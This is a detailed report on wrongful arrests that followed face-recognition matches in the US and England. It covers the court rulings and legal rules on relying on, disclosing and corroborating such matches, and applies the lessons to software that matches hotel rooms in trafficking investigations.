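The complaint describes another arrest by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, that of Jalil Richardson from Charlotte, North Carolina. After an incorrect face search and a line-up, police suspected him of stealing a car. They brought him to Florida, where he spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Richardson says he lost his job, his home and custody of two children (Oladeji, 2026, *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest*).

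Payne (2026) describes a third man, whom she calls Nick, in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. Deputies arrested him at the supermarket where he was an assistant manager, accusing him of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. The case cost him $45,000.

Three known cases in one area might mean that its police check matches unusually badly, or that local reporters and lawyers have looked harder for such cases since the first became public. Without the number of face searches and arrests in Jacksonville and elsewhere, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

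### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a woman who used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks. They suspected Angela Lipps, who lives in Tennessee and says she has never been to Fargo.

The match came from detectives in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), they ran the photographs on the suspects' fake IDs through their own software and got Lipps's name. Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance pictures of the woman in the bank. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out that the person using a fake ID may not be the person in its photograph.

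The software could therefore have matched the photograph correctly and still have led police to the wrong woman. The same mistake could happen in a hotel search if a trafficker put an old photograph in a new advertisement. An analyst could identify the hotel correctly even though the victim had left it months before.

Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that a Fargo detective also compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph. But he already had her name from West Fargo, so he was judging only whether she resembled the suspect, and the software had probably supplied someone who did. The prosecutor's office then reviewed the case and did not stop it. According to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), Zibolski said his department had overlooked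 steps that a supervisor might have suggested.

West Fargo's detectives had the same match but did not ask prosecutors to charge Lipps, because they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. The search result therefore cannot be the reason only one of the two departments pursued her.

Police arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in custody. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that she first appeared in a North Dakota court on 31 October, but that the detective did not learn she was in the state until 5 December. Her lawyer agreed to an interview on 19 December. Four days later, police, prosecutors and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges, but prosecutors could refile them. An interview in July might have spared her most of her time in custody.

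Fargo police first said they had used the right safeguards. Zibolski then apologised for the department's mistakes but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He also banned his officers from using other departments' face searches. Lipps has sued the city and the detective for $10 million. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told A&E that the police had fingerprints and DNA from the real culprit, which would have been far stronger evidence than another look at her photograph. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), the police deny that they broke the law, which could be true even though they arrested the wrong person.

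### Alvi Choudhury and the officers' own comparison

In the English case that Wilding and Booth reported, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. A retrospective search had matched footage of the burglar to Choudhury's custody photograph, which the police had only because of an earlier arrest that had not led to a charge. Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than he did.

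The force said that the arrest was based on the officers' own visual assessment after the match, and that racial profiling had played no part. This means that officers compared the two faces and accepted the match, as participants in the laboratory studies often did. A rule requiring that comparison before an arrest would therefore not have helped Choudhury, though calling his employer or checking his phone's location might have.

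### Five ways the checks failed

The cases involve at least five kinds of failure, and most involve several at once. Each has an equivalent in a hotel search.

| Failure | Clearest cases | Equivalent in a hotel search |
|---|---|---|
| Someone compared the images and got it wrong | Mayfield, Choudhury | An analyst accepts another branch of the same chain |
| The second check was not independent | Mayfield, Lipps | A colleague reviews a report that already names the hotel |
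| A witness saw the machine's pick | Williams, Dillon, Richardson | Police show a victim pictures of the candidate hotel and ask if this was the place |
| Police did not check an alibi or ignored evidence against the match | Dillon, Choudhury | Nobody checks whether the hotel had the same decor on the date in question |
| Someone described a lead as an identification | Dillon | A report names one hotel and does not mention that ten others look the same |

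Better comparison would mainly address the first failure. It could not have prevented the confusion in Fargo about which photograph West Fargo had searched. A warning on the result seems to do little by itself, since Detroit's document had one and Jacksonville Beach's policy contained much the same wording.

The third failure may be easy to overlook with hotels because asking a victim seems natural. A victim who remembers a brown headboard will recognise it in any branch that has one. It would be better to ask first what she remembers of the building, such as the car park, the lift or the view from the window, and then compare her answers with several candidate hotels, so that her description actually corroborates the match.

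Evidence against a match can also easily go unused. The Spanish laboratory's result and Dillon's plate records both gave reason to doubt the matches, and both existed before the arrests.

### Why counts of wrongful arrests differ

Published counts of wrongful arrests in the United States after face searches range from eight to 15. The lowest is from a *Washington Post* analysis cited by CaraComp. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* gives "over a dozen", and the complaint in Dillon's case refers to 15 known cases.

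Much of the difference arises because cases can take years to become public. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in Oklahoma in June 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public. Leaving aside a disputed case from 2015, the complaint lists eight people whom police had wrongly arrested by the end of 2023. Only six of those cases were public by then, so a count made at that time would have missed at least a quarter of them.

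The counts also depend on which cases qualify. The complaint names 15 people, counting both Dillon and Willie Allen Lynch, or 14 without Lynch. Jacksonville police arrested Lynch over a $50 drug sale in 2015, and a court convicted him, though he maintained that the software had picked the wrong man. A count limited to cases in which prosecutors dropped the charges would exclude him, but someone who distrusts his conviction might include him.

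Whether some other cases count depends on the definition. In Reno, an officer arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's face-recognition system labeled him a "100 percent match" for a trespasser. Wilkins reports that Killinger spent 12 hours under arrest. He would belong on a list of arrests that relied on face recognition but not on a list of searches by police, because the casino ran the system. The ACLU of Minnesota describes Kylese Perryman's lawsuit against officials in Minnesota. That case is also missing from the complaint's list of earlier cases. Nick's story came out two months after the complaint.

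None of these totals include Mayfield, whose case involved a fingerprint, or Choudhury, whom police arrested in England. They also usually exclude people whom police questioned or searched but did not arrest, although a wrong hotel lead would most often result in questioning or a search without an arrest.

### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

The rate of wrongful arrests cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many arrests American police have made after face searches. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 0.3% of a hypothetical total of 5,000, but 0.003% of 500,000. The count of 15 is also a minimum, since some wrongful arrests will never become public.

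The Mayfield investigation produced a similar figure. Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about wrong identifications, told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that he saw 25 to 30 wrong identifications and that all but one began with a computer search. This fits the idea that searches of large databases turn up similar prints from different people that can mislead examiners. But calculating how much more often such matches are wrong would require knowing what share of all identifications began with a computer search.

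The people in the known cases are also unusual. At least five of the 15 people in the complaint lived in another state or hundreds of miles from the crime, which makes it easier to prove that a match was wrong. An innocent man who lives near the crime and spent the evening home alone may have no way to prove his innocence. He might plead guilty to get out of jail sooner, and his case would then look like a correct match.

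According to CaraComp, police skipped at least one basic investigative step in all eight of the *Washington Post*'s cases. Skipping these steps probably causes wrongful arrests, but the eight cases cannot show how much it contributes, because they include no correct arrests for comparison. If police also skip these steps in most correct arrests, the omissions would still have allowed the errors, but they would be a poor way to predict which arrests are wrong.

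Errors that someone catches rarely become public. West Fargo's decision not to charge Lipps became news only because Fargo did charge her. Operators may reject candidates who look much like the suspect every day without any journalist hearing about it. Missed matches are even harder to detect. If an analyst scrolls past the right hotel, they will probably record in the case file that the search found nothing, and the child's family may never know that the hotel was on the list.

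## What courts have required

No court appears to have published a ruling on a hotel-room match made by software. Prosecutors can often avoid the issue. If the police go to the hotel and find the trafficker's name in the guest register, prosecutors can present the register to the jury instead of the search. Guilty pleas also end most American criminal cases before a judge has to rule on the evidence.

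American courts have ruled on matches of licence plates, faces and known abuse images. Most of these rulings bind only one state or group of states, and some are preliminary, but they suggest how a judge would approach a hotel match.

### Acting on a match alone

Officers can question a hotel clerk without any evidence. To stop someone briefly, they need reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts that point to a crime. An arrest or a search warrant requires probable cause, which for a search means a "fair probability" of finding evidence in a particular place. The US Supreme Court has declined to express probable cause as a percentage.

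*Green v. San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals case, concerned a match that nobody had confirmed by eye. A camera on a police car misread one digit of Denise Green's licence plate and matched it to a stolen truck. The officers in that car could not read the plate in the camera's blurry picture, so they radioed the result to colleagues. A sergeant stopped Green's car without reading the whole plate, and officers handcuffed her at gunpoint.

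The court treated an unconfirmed match as insufficient on its own to justify a stop. It left a jury to decide whether the sergeant had reasonably relied on his colleagues. San Francisco police trained officers to confirm the plate by eye, but no policy specified whether the officers with the camera or the officer making the stop had to do it. A hotel match could similarly go unchecked if an NCMEC analyst and a local detective each assume that the other has confirmed it. A plate is also much easier to confirm than a hotel room, because an officer can read the plate number on the car.

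A federal judge in Kentucky went further in November 2026, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established rights. But the ruling came on a motion to dismiss, when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the detective can still try to show he had other evidence.

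### What the judge who signs a warrant needs to know

A judge considering a warrant usually sees only the officer's sworn statement, called an affidavit. *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025) dealt with an Ohio affidavit that left out a face search.

Street cameras in Cleveland recorded a man shooting someone in February 2024. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with the same build, hairstyle, clothing and walk go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a regional police intelligence centre, which used Clearview AI, a face-search product, and suggested Qeyeon Tolbert as a match. Detectives learned that he was on parole at Apartment 1 in the building they had been watching.

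In his affidavit, the detective wrote that police had "received an identification" through the centre. He did not mention face recognition or the centre's warning that results were only "investigative leads". *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) adds that the search had returned at least eight photographs and that the centre called Tolbert a "likely match" in its email. Officers searched the apartment and found a pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit. The trial judge excluded this evidence and compared the centre to an anonymous informant.

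The appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025 without finding the warrant valid. It sent the case back because the trial judge had not made the findings that two legal tests require.

The first test comes from *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). The defendant has to show that the officer made a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. An omission counts if the officer meant it to mislead the judge or was reckless about whether it would. The court then removes the false material and asks whether the rest still amounts to probable cause.

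The second test comes from *State v. Castagnola* (2015), an Ohio case in which a suspect said he had looked up an address in court records. A detective inferred that he had done so online, from his computer, but presented this as fact. A hidden inference like this matters if it bears directly on the judge's decision and the reasoning behind it is complex enough that the judge should have had a chance to test it. The statement "Software and an analyst identified the hotel" similarly presents an inference as fact.

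After the case went back, the trial court excluded the evidence again, and the prosecution filed a second appeal, which appears to be undecided. The prosecution argues that detectives had seen the suspect use a front door that opens only into Apartment 1, so the warrant did not depend on the face search. The ACLU replies that the affidavit did not mention where the door led. If the prosecution is right about the door, the police had useful corroboration and failed to give it to the judge.

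The argument about the apartment applies especially to hotels. The ACLU cites an Ohio ruling that a warrant for a whole multi-unit building is generally void when there is probable cause to search only some of the units. A room match usually identifies only the hotel, which may have two hundred rooms. Judges also consider how old the information is, and the guest in a room today may have nothing to do with a photograph from last month. Even if the match to the hotel were certain, it would rarely justify searching a room unless the police also knew which room it was and had reason to think that evidence was still there.

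A candid affidavit identifying a hotel from an image match could state that the software returned 100 candidates, that an analyst chose one because of its lamp and carpet, and that nine other branches of the chain have the same fittings. It could then give independent evidence, such as a booking in the suspect's name, so the judge could see how much of the case depended on the match.

### Whether a person has looked

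Internet companies use hashes, which are short codes computed from files, to find known images of child abuse. Changing a single pixel changes an exact hash. SHA-1, one type of exact hash, has 2¹⁶⁰ possible codes, so the chance that two unrelated files share one is about 1 in 10⁴⁸. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, allow for resizing and small edits, so they find more copies, but a match does not prove that two files are identical. Both methods look for copies of one picture, while hotel software usually compares different pictures.

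When a hash matches, the company reports the file to NCMEC, which passes the report to the police. Often no employee of the company has opened that user's file. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether an officer then needs a warrant to open it.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. Under the private-search doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant but may not go beyond it. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel and found white powder, so federal agents could look inside the parcel without a warrant. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), employees who received boxes of film by mistake had read the descriptions on the boxes but had not watched the films, so the FBI needed a warrant to watch them. Courts disagree about whether a hash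 match is more like looking inside the parcel or reading the descriptions on the boxes.

| Case | Federal appeals court | Did police need a warrant to open the file? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reddick* (2018) | Fifth Circuit | No | Conviction stood |
| *Miller* (2020) | Sixth Circuit | No | Conviction stood |
| *Wilson* (2021) | Ninth Circuit | Yes | Court overturned the conviction |
| *Maher* (2024) | Second Circuit | Yes | Conviction stood because police had acted in good faith |

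In *Reddick*, the court reasoned that the detective's viewing only confirmed what the hash match had already shown. The *Miller* court required a "virtual certainty" that the file was a copy of an image a Google employee had viewed before. It found that the match met this standard, but Miller had not challenged the reliability of Google's method. A court might rule differently if a defendant did, especially if the company had used a perceptual hash.

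The *Wilson* court focused less on whether the match was right than on what new information the agent gained by opening the files. Google's report had given the category of the images but had not described them. The Google employee had also looked only at a copy from someone else's account. A California court had reached the opposite conclusion in a separate state prosecution of Wilson. The *Maher* court agreed with *Wilson* that a computer's comparison of hashes did not allow police to look at a file that nobody at Google had viewed.

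Police can avoid the dispute by getting a warrant before they open the file, and a hash match is usually strong enough evidence for one. If a company employee has already viewed the user's own file, officers can generally view the same file without a warrant.

Review by an NCMEC analyst may not have the same effect. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four pictures attached to an email, and an NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four pictures. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled that NCMEC was a governmental entity or at least acted as the government's agent, so the analyst's review was itself a government search.

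Human review can catch the machine's mistakes in these cases, as it can with the licence plate in *Green*, but opening a private file also intrudes on someone's privacy, however accurate the machine is. Hotel searches often start from a public advertisement, which police can view without a warrant. If the photograph comes from a private account, police may need a warrant before an analyst can start. *Reddick* and *Miller* would give little support to police who acted on an unreviewed hotel match, because a similarity score falls far short of virtual certainty.

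### What the defence must receive

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and is material, meaning it could have affected the result. Courts have differed on how this rule applies to the other candidates a face search returns.

In *Lynch v. State* (2018), the software had returned other possible matches besides Willie Allen Lynch, but the prosecution did not give him their photographs. A Florida appeals court upheld his conviction. Lynch had to show a reasonable probability that the photographs would have changed the verdict, and the court reasoned that he could not because he had not shown that the other people resembled him. It is almost impossible to show that without seeing the photographs. The court's better argument was that jurors had compared the detectives' photographs of the drug seller with Lynch himself.

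In *State v. Arteaga*, a 2023 New Jersey appeals decision, Mawla took a broader view. A New Jersey search had found no match for a robbery suspect, but a later search by New York police returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. The court ordered prosecutors to hand over thirteen items, including the software's name and source code, its error rates, every edited copy of the query image, the candidate list with ranks and scores, and any notes comparing Arteaga with the other candidates. A defence expert had explained why the defence needed them.

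The two decisions differ partly because of timing. Lynch had already been tried, so he had to show that the missing material could have changed the verdict. Arteaga asked before trial, in a state where the defence can get most relevant material automatically. A defendant who waits until an appeal to ask for the candidate list therefore has a much harder task, and someone who never learns that police ran a search cannot ask for it.

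New Jersey's highest court narrowed *Arteaga* in June 2026. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Justice Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that the thirteen items were not a checklist for every case, but that a fair trial would usually require at least basic information about the search. The ACLU of New Jersey called the decision one of the first of its kind from a state high court, according to The Jersey Vindicator.

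The *Miles* case shows how much a candidate list can add to an officer's report of a match. After a fatal shooting, an informant who had not witnessed it identified a man in street video by his nickname and gave police the man's Instagram account. An officer searched with the profile picture and reported "a positive match" to Tybear Miles. The prosecution later produced the results of what appear to be two searches. In one, Miles ranked eighth out of ten, which "a positive match" describes very badly. In the other, five pictures of him took the first five places, followed by five other people.

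Prosecutors argued that the search was only an investigative tool, that they would not use it at trial, and that the informant's tip would have led police to Miles anyway. Fasciale found the search relevant because it could help the defence challenge the people who later identified Miles in video stills, criticise the investigation, and argue that someone else was guilty. The defence could do all of this even if prosecutors never showed the result to a jury.

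The table gives the main items from the ruling and what they might mean for a hotel search.

| Item | Ruling in *Miles* | In a hotel search |
|---|---|---|
| Name, maker and version of the software | Disclose | The version of the network and the date of the database |
| Original and edited query images | Disclose | The photograph before and after software filled in the erased victim |
| Candidate list with ranks and scores | Disclose; the prosecution had already provided part | The list before the analyst removed or reordered anything |
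| Analyst's report and notes on other candidates | Disclose | The reasons for rejecting other branches of the chain |
| Analyst's name and training | Disclose | The same |
| Source code | Not at this stage | The network's code and trained values |

The edited image matters more in hotel searches than in most face searches, because the defence has to compare it with the original to find out whether an object added in editing, such as a lamp, helped a hotel rank first. If the original is an illegal image, federal law generally lets the defence inspect it only at a government-controlled site.

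New Jersey uses a two-step test for source code and other trade secrets. The party that wants to keep the material secret must show good cause, and then the defendant must show a particular need for it. Miles's lawyer told the court that he did not yet know whether the code would help. A neural network's code often would not help, since it does not show which rooms the network confuses. A defence expert would probably learn more by running the same query again and counting the other hotels that score almost as high.

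Such a test requires records, and the facial recognition cases suggest that police do not always have them. In *Miles*, the New Jersey State Police found no record of a search, and it remained unclear which agency had produced the results. A hotel search has a similar weakness, because NCMEC runs it but a local prosecutor has to disclose it. TraffickCam's database also keeps changing, so a search a year later may not reproduce the original list.

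### When a jury may hear about the match

A prosecutor presenting the software's result as scientific evidence has to show that the method is reliable. Some states use the *Frye* test, which requires that the relevant experts generally accept the method. Federal courts and most states use a version of the *Daubert* test, under which judges consider whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use and whether experts accept it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 also requires sufficient data and a reliable application of the method to the case.

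In *State v. Archambault* (2024), a Minnesota trial judge applied the state's version of *Frye* to a face search, in a decision that the ACLU attached to its Ohio brief. An analyst had searched with a still of a man carrying a television out of a clinic during unrest. FaceVACS, software from the product family that NPL later tested for British police, returned 20 booking photographs. The analyst ruled out several men, compared the suspect with Gerald Archambault by eye, and passed on Archambault's name as a possible lead. She did not keep the search results.

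The judge excluded the evidence because the software and the process around it "do not reliably and consistently produce accurate results". His ruling therefore covered the analyst's review as well as the algorithm, and her review did not make the result admissible. But he let the prosecution continue because an independent tip had also named Archambault. Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and they might admit results from a different system that performed better in tests.

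Hotel matching would have difficulty under *Daubert*'s error-rate factor, because nobody has published how often analysts accept a wrong hotel. A prosecutor could cite a study of fingerprint examiners, but that would show only that other people can do a different task. A test of analysts on real rooms would be much more relevant.

Photographs must also be authenticated, which means the prosecutor has to offer enough evidence for a jury to find that a picture is what the prosecutor says it is. Usually, someone who knows the room testifies that the picture shows it accurately. A hotel match involves at least two pictures, and the prosecutor needs evidence of where each came from. The website's records might show the source of the advertisement. The stored picture may be harder to authenticate if it came from an unknown traveller, although the upload date and GPS position would help. Authenticating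 both pictures would still not show that they depict the same hotel.

The rule against hearsay, which limits the use of statements made outside court, may not exclude the software's ranking. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit considered a Google Earth image on which the program had automatically placed a marker at a set of coordinates. The court ruled that the marker was not hearsay because no person had made the statement, and that doubts about a machine's accuracy should be addressed under the rules for authenticating evidence.

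In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not introduce a laboratory report through the testimony of an analyst who had neither performed nor observed the test. If an analyst writes a TraffickCam report for use in a prosecution, the defence could probably insist on questioning that analyst about any hotels left out of it.

### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence when a party offers it without an expert and the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The rule is meant to cover situations such as a detective trying to show the jury a candidate list without an expert to explain it. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

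The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took public comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force and could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, because any version would need the Supreme Court's approval and time for Congress to object.

The rule would matter most to a prosecutor who wanted to show a jury a hotel's similarity score without calling an expert who could be questioned about it. It would not apply in state trials unless states copied it, or to warrant applications, which are exempt from most of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It would therefore not have changed what the Cleveland detective had to tell the judge.

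### Proving the room without the software

A prosecutor can use a hotel match to find better evidence and then leave the match out of the trial. A witness's account may also be enough to identify the location. The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Key* (2018) summarizes a federal appeals decision in a case where the mother of a 15-year-old girl told police which motel her daughter was in, so no image search was necessary. The defendant consented to a search of his room, and the court allowed the evidence from it. In another case, the victim could describe the building from memory.

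Hotel records can connect a person to a room and a date, which a visual match cannot do. A manager can testify about the register, key-card logs and payments, or certify them as business records. Police cannot always demand the register on the spot. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show guest records to police without first giving the hotels a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. Officers can ask for the hotel's consent, or get a subpoena or a warrant.

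A site visit produces new photographs and a witness who can explain them. With the hotel's permission, a detective could photograph an empty room from the same position as the camera in the advertisement and testify about where and when she took the picture. Jurors could then compare the two pictures themselves. The hotel's permission is not enough if a guest is staying in the room, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Stoner v. California* (1964) that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room.

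Jurors who compare the two pictures can mistake look-alikes for a match, just as an analyst can. An employee of the chain could help by testifying which branches bought the headboard and when each one renovated. Damage that appears in both pictures, such as a burn on a particular desk, would be stronger evidence than matching furniture. SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, has a guide to admissibility for image examiners who testify about such details, *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025).

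Suppose the register shows the suspect in room 214 on the night of the advertisement, and the detective's photograph of that room shows the same burn on the desk. The jury would have good evidence of the location even if the software had ranked the hotel 60th. Under the reasoning in *Miles*, the defence could still ask for the software's full list, because the 59 hotels ranked higher might include one with a similar room that nobody visited.

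## What agencies and legislators have required

Legislators and agencies have written many rules for checking face matches, but apparently none specifically for matches of hotel rooms. Some face-match rules require only that a trained person look at the result. The strictest prohibit police from seeking an arrest warrant until they have evidence that did not come from the software. The table gives an example of each safeguard.

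| Safeguard | Example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviewer | Maryland: a trained person must verify a face match | In force since October 2024 |
| Second reviewer | EU AI Act: two competent people must separately confirm an identification | Due to apply from 2 December 2027, but countries can exempt police |
| Corroboration before arrest | Detroit: a face match plus a line-up is never enough for an arrest warrant | In force; a federal court can enforce it until 2028 |
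| Limits on line-ups | Detroit: no line-up on the strength of a face match alone | The same |
| Logging | EU AI Act: the system must record who verified a match | Due to apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Disclosure | Washington State: agencies must tell defendants about a face search before trial | In force since July 2021 |
| Audit | UK: a new watchdog would monitor police compliance | Proposed on 4 November 2026; still awaiting a bill in mid-November |

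Detroit's rules come from the lawsuit Robert Williams brought after his wrongful arrest. He and the city formalised a settlement on 28 June 2024, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

### Training and competence

The FBI and INTERPOL, the international police organisation, both have trained staff review face search results before investigators receive them. FBI specialists compare the returned faces by eye and normally pass on only one or two likely candidates, which bureau policy treats as leads, not positive identifications. INTERPOL's officers review the results of each search and report "potential candidate", "no candidate" or "inconclusive". "No candidate" is a useful standard answer because the right person may not be in the database. Both procedures are internal policy, so either organisation could change its own without new legislation.

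Washington State's law requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal effects, meaning review by trained people with the authority to change the decision. The EU's AI Act similarly requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Suppliers must also design these systems so that reviewers can remain aware of automation bias (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

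None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for reviewers. This is a serious gap because Australian passport officers with years of experience did no better than students at checking candidate lists. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. Even after researchers warned students that some labels were wrong, the students accepted most of the false "same" labels. Requiring reviewers to pass a test on lists with known answers would address the problem more directly.

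In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-25-21, on how federal agencies use AI. It has extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train and assess its operators, and give those affected a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. But agencies decide what an operator's assessment involves, so an agency could presumably comply with a short quiz on policy.

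### The two-person check

Article 14(5) of the AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The same paragraph exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person requirement where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A government can therefore exempt its police, although they can do more harm with a wrong match than most other users can. As a result, the rules for detectives may differ between countries such as France and Poland.

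The check may also be weaker than it sounds. According to a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the two people can be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. Neither passage requires blind verification, so a second reviewer could see the first one's "yes", glance at the faces and click "confirm". Even a blind second reviewer adds little if both reviewers make the same mistakes, as in the earlier example of standard chain rooms.

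In Utah, when a trained state employee finds a probable match, a second trained person must agree before the police receive the result. The state does not require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer.

In Detroit, two supervisors must approve a detective's request for an arrest warrant after a face search. They review the whole case, so they could notice that nobody had checked an alibi, which another comparison of the same photographs could not reveal. Detroit police told Michigan Public that their own policy, written after Williams's arrest, included "three independent sign offs" (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024).

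### Three strengths of corroboration rule

The weakest rules only label the result. Detroit had such a rule from 2019. Under it, a result was "an investigative lead" that officers must not treat as a positive identification, according to an ACLU of Maryland letter about Maryland State Police policy. In 2023 Detroit police nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Fortune (2024) reported that after she sued, the police chief, James White, announced that officers would need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime.

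Stronger rules forbid police to rely solely on a match, as Washington State does for establishing probable cause. The US Department of Homeland Security adopted a similar rule for enforcement actions in a 2023 directive, but it is unclear whether that directive is still in force. It later disappeared from the department's website, and *Wired* reported in early 2026 that the department had quietly removed its general limits on face recognition. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that immigration officials had told him they treated a match from their phone app as definitive, even if the person had a birth certificate showing American citizenship.

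"Not solely" is a low standard, because almost any second fact satisfies it. In the earlier hotel calculation, the odds that an accepted match was right were 1.7, or 63%. Suppose that an investigator adds a fact that is only 1.1 times as likely to be true of the right hotel as of a wrong one, such as its being near a motorway:

$$1.7 \times 1.1 = 1.87, \qquad P = \frac{1.87}{2.87} \approx 65\%.$$

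The phone records in the same calculation raised the probability to 94%. Under a rule against relying solely on the match, both kinds of evidence would count as sufficient.

Article 26(10) of the AI Act prohibits police from making a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on the output" of a system that identifies people after the event. This wording is also weak, because police could argue that a decision no longer rests solely on the output once an officer has compared the two faces. If courts accepted that argument, human review alone would satisfy the rule, and police would not need evidence from outside the pictures.

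The strongest rules specify which evidence counts toward probable cause. Maryland requires additional, independently obtained evidence before a match can support probable cause. Detroit's settlement is more specific, requiring detectives to document independent investigative steps that establish probable cause without the face match or any line-up (ACLU, *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement*, 2024). Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, told Fortune that police could still get a lead from the software and then do "old-fashioned police work".

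Robert Dillon's case shows why Detroit's exclusion of line-ups matters. Police had a face match and a witness who picked him from six photographs, which would have met a "not solely" rule but not Detroit's.

### Line-ups after a face search

Detroit police are not allowed to hold a line-up until they have independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime. Even then, they cannot use the photograph that the software matched. Because of the angle or an old haircut, that photograph may look more like the culprit than the suspect usually does. Using a different photograph should reduce that bias, but an innocent look-alike will often resemble the culprit in other photographs too.

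Witnesses must state how confident they are, and nobody may tell them that face recognition produced a lead. They see the photographs one at a time, so they cannot compare all six and choose the closest. The ACLU describes this method as best practice for reducing false identifications, but psychologists disagree about it. Witnesses shown photographs this way tend to make fewer wrong picks but also fewer right ones, so they may only be more cautious.

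A similar rule would suit hotels. Police who want to ask a victim about a hotel could first find other evidence for it, then show her pictures that the software did not match to the advertisement.

### Logs and disclosure

Detroit's search forms must record the quality of the submitted photograph and how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database but did not come up in the search. Recording the missing photographs is a clever check that takes little effort. For example, suppose the database holds one other photograph of the suspect, which would appear in the results 80% of the time if he were the culprit but 10% of the time if he only resembled the culprit. If it does not appear, the odds that he is the culprit are multiplied by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so even odds would fall to a probability of about 18%.

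The check would be less informative for hotels, because a hotel's other photographs may show the lobby, a suite or the room before a renovation. An analyst could make the check more useful by counting only photographs of the same type of room from around the same date.

The AI Act will require remote biometric identification systems to log when each search took place, which database the system used, which submitted images led to a match, and who verified the results. This minimum list does not include the other candidates or their scores, so a system could comply without recording that ten people resembled the submitted image almost equally. Tybear Miles's lawyers needed that kind of information. The list also omits submitted images that led to no match, so auditors could not use these logs to look for missed matches.

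Deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Robert Dillon was arrested about nine months after the search that produced his name, so a police force that kept logs for only six months could delete them before the suspect knew they existed. Article 26(10) also requires police to document each use in the case file and report annually to regulators. Regulators can get this documentation on request, but the article does not mention defendants, who would have to rely on national rules of criminal procedure for access.

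Washington state law requires agencies to tell a defendant about a face recognition search in good time before trial, and Maryland law requires prosecutors to disclose which systems and databases police used. According to the ACLU summary, Detroit's settlement requires police only to give the forms to the prosecutor, after which they "may be available" to the defence. This requirement applies whenever police used face recognition in an investigation and someone is charged, even if the search pointed to a different person, which the defendant may want to know. Michigan Public reported a stronger duty, under which police and prosecutors would have to inform defence lawyers.

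The settlement also required Detroit police to review every case since 2017 in which they had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. If the only evidence was a face match, or a match plus a line-up, police had to tell the prosecutor. Unlike most of the other rules, which protect only future suspects, this audit could help people already arrested.

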